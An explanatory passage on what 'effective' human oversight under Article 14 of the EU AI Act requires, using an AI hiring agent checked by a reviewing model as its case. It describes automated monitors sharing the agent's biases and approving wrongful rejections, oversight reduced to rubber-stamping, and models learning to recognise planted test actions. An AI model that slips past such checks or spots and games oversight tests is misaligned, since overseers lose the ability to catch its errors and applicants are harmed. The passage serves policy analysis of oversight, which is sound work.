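But the word "effectively" in Article 14 would mean very little if habitual clicking were enough. The article also requires that the people in charge be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This requirement evidently addresses the risk that a person is present without checking anything, which Anthropic's study of testers later showed can happen.

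A stricter interpretation would require a person to properly judge every rejection. This follows the phrase "natural persons" closely and protects applicants from a weakness that the agent and the reviewing model share. If both models mark people down for career gaps, the reviewing model will approve those mistaken rejections, but a recruiter might notice them.

The main objection is cost. Making 300 careful checks a day, at five minutes each, would take 25 hours, the work of about three full-time recruiters. A startup that could not afford this would probably go back to fast clicking. It could legally keep the automated reviewer as well, but if regulators gave it no credit for doing so, it might drop the reviewer to save money. The law's wording also gives some support to a less demanding view. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally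 requires two people to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could also have required a person to confirm every decision in every high-risk system, but they did not.

The second design fits better with Article 14's stated purpose of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the article, oversight should also match a system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. On this view, the reviewer is a tool that helps the recruiter decide where to look.

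The danger is that firms would keep reducing human involvement. In OpenAI's snapshot of its internal use, only three of 10,000 actions reached a person. That may work well for a coding agent, but it is hard to call it human oversight. Firms also write and label many of their own tests, and Claude Code's early auto mode did far worse on the ambiguous tasks that outside researchers chose.

The wording best supports a combination in which a person has real power to stop the system and reverse its decisions, and the firm should be able to show that the whole arrangement catches mistakes. An automated reviewer can help catch mistakes but cannot entirely replace the person. Regulators and courts have not yet settled the question, and the missing EU standards may eventually resolve part of it.

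Which safeguards become industry norms will depend largely on how regulators check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Under a checklist, a company would pass even if its recruiter approved every AI recommendation without reviewing it.

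The startup could run a basic experiment cheaply by planting 30 clearly wrong rejections of invented applicants over a few weeks and requiring its oversight to miss no more than two. If each planted case is an independent test, oversight that catches 95% of such mistakes would pass about 81% of the time. Oversight that catches 80% would pass about 4% of the time, and the recruiter who notices two in ten would almost never pass. It is hard to make the planted cases as varied as real mistakes, and obvious ones would make the oversight look better than it is.

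Responsibility is also split between firms. The startup designs the product, but its customer decides how many rejections each recruiter handles. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the Act for focusing on the firms that provide AI systems and doing too little to address design and context as causes of over-reliance. Even if a startup included a clear warning about careless approval, the customer could still give one recruiter 300 decisions a day.

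The SAFE AI Act would raise the same question, because it would let the government's AI standards centre require frontier companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If the centre required a set number of human approvals, a laboratory could comply even if its employees clicked without reading. It would be harder to fake compliance with a requirement to catch a set share of planted actions, though the laboratory would have to keep replacing those actions as its models and employees learned to recognise them.
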